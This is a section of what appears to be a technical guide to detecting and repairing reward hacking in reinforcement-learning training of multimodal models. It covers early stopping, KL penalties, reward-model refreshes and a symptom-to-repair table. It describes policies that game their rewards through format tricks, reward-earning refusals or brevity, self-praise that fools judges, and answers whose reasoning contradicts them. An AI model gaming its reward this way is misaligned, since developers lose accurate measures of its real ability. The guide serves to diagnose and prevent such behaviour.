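### Stopping early

Early stopping requires no change to the reward. The developer saves checkpoints regularly, runs the independent measure on each and keeps the one that scores best. The developer should still measure the final result on questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

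Comparing checkpoints question by question makes it easier to recognize a real decline. Suppose that, out of 500 validation questions, the latest checkpoint misses 30 that the best earlier checkpoint answered correctly and correctly answers 12 that the earlier one missed. The net loss is 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it is probably real. If the counts were 15 and 12, the difference would be no reason to stop.

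When to stop training depends on which measure the developer uses. In the run by Jia and colleagues, a developer who needed reasoning that supports the answers should have stopped more than 100 steps before the end, although accuracy alone gave little reason to stop then. If the chosen measure falls from the first checkpoint onward, the developer has to return to the SFT baseline and repair the reward.

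A detector for reward hacking can also be used to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tried this with a text-only model. In GPT-4's comparisons, stopping this way produced better responses than using a KL penalty with the same kind of reward model.

### A stronger KL penalty

A KL penalty mainly slows the policy's learning. The multimodal models in the study by Yao and colleagues learned to exploit their rewards even with a KL coefficient of 0.04. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly finds that, for image generators, a KL penalty made the reward grow more slowly, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached the same reward. Combining several rewards delayed the hacking but did not eliminate it, and the paper still recommends early stopping.

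A developer who tests a stronger penalty should therefore compare checkpoints with equal reward. After an equal number of steps, the penalized run may look better only because it has learned less. A slower run is still useful when independent evaluation is expensive, because the policy changes less between evaluations. But the penalty also slows useful learning, which is why the GLM developers removed it.

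### Refreshing the reward and the data

To refresh a reward model during training, the developer collects responses from the current policy, has people label them, and refits the reward model before continuing. The new labels must come from a source that doesn't share the old reward model's weakness. If the policy has learned to praise its own answers, a judge that gives higher scores for that praise will repeat the error.

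The multimodal evidence for refreshing the reward model is indirect. Li and colleagues showed that multimodal reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses, which is a reason to refresh them, but didn't test refreshed models in reinforcement learning. Giving the reward model captions, as Sun and colleagues did, or varying a judge's criteria through rubric dropout can reduce some errors without new labels. Scores from before and after a refresh aren't comparable, so the developer should score the saved baseline responses again with the refreshed model.

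A hand-written reward can also change during training. Wang and colleagues describe Vision-R1, which raises the overlap a predicted box needs to earn reward, so that the policy doesn't keep producing rough boxes.

Lv and colleagues alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning because they found that longer reinforcement learning brought no lasting improvement and could damage general visual ability. After the reinforcement learning stage, they fine-tuned the model on correct responses to questions it had failed. This fine-tuning raised benchmark scores by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, so it looks more like a safe way to finish training than a major repair.

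Sometimes the training questions need repair. Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about computer-generated collisions, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on real videos fell from 70.7% to 44.0% on the NExT-QA questions and from 62.1% to 36.9% on a broader set. When they added real-video questions to the training data and kept the same type of reward, the model scored 69.7% and 59.8%. They have no record of how many answers the scoring program could read, so part of the drop may come from answers in a format it could not read. A developer who sees a similar drop should check for unreadable answers before changing the data.

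### From symptom to repair

Several of these causes can occur in the same run, so the developer should repeat the check after each repair.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward jumps early, but task results barely change | The policy has learned the answer format | Score the same responses with strict and lenient rules | Teach the format in SFT and reduce the format reward |
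| More refusals or very short answers | Refusing or brevity earns too much | Run stock refusals and empty answers through the reward code | Change the payoffs and the length penalty |
| Extra boxes, keywords or object names | The reward counts matches but not errors | Add false items to good responses and score them again | Penalize false items or use a verifier that checks claims |
| The training judge's score rises while an answer key or stronger judge shows a decline | The policy exploits a weakness in the judge | Remove the suspicious passages and grade again | Correct the judge and return to an earlier checkpoint |
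| Training without images brings much of the same gain | Better reasoning, format learning or text shortcuts | Test without images and on image pairs with one changed fact | Include training questions that require looking |
| Correct answers with false visual claims | The answer reward trains perception poorly | Check the visual claims separately | Add a perception reward or checklist |
| Correct answers that contradict the reasoning | The reward covers only the final answer | Extract both conclusions and compare them | Rank the correct responses by their reasoning |
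| Answers stay the same when the frames are shuffled | The questions don't need frame order, or the policy ignores it | Test on questions that need frame order | Train on such questions and keep any penalty small |
| Results rise and then fall | Overoptimization | Compare checkpoints question by question | Keep the best checkpoint and stop earlier |
| Results fall on tasks outside the training data | Narrow data, or a faulty reward for one task | Check that answers are readable, then test each task separately | Broaden the data or repair the faulty reward |
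| The gain disappears with another seed | Chance | Repeat the training run | Leave the reward alone until a difference persists |
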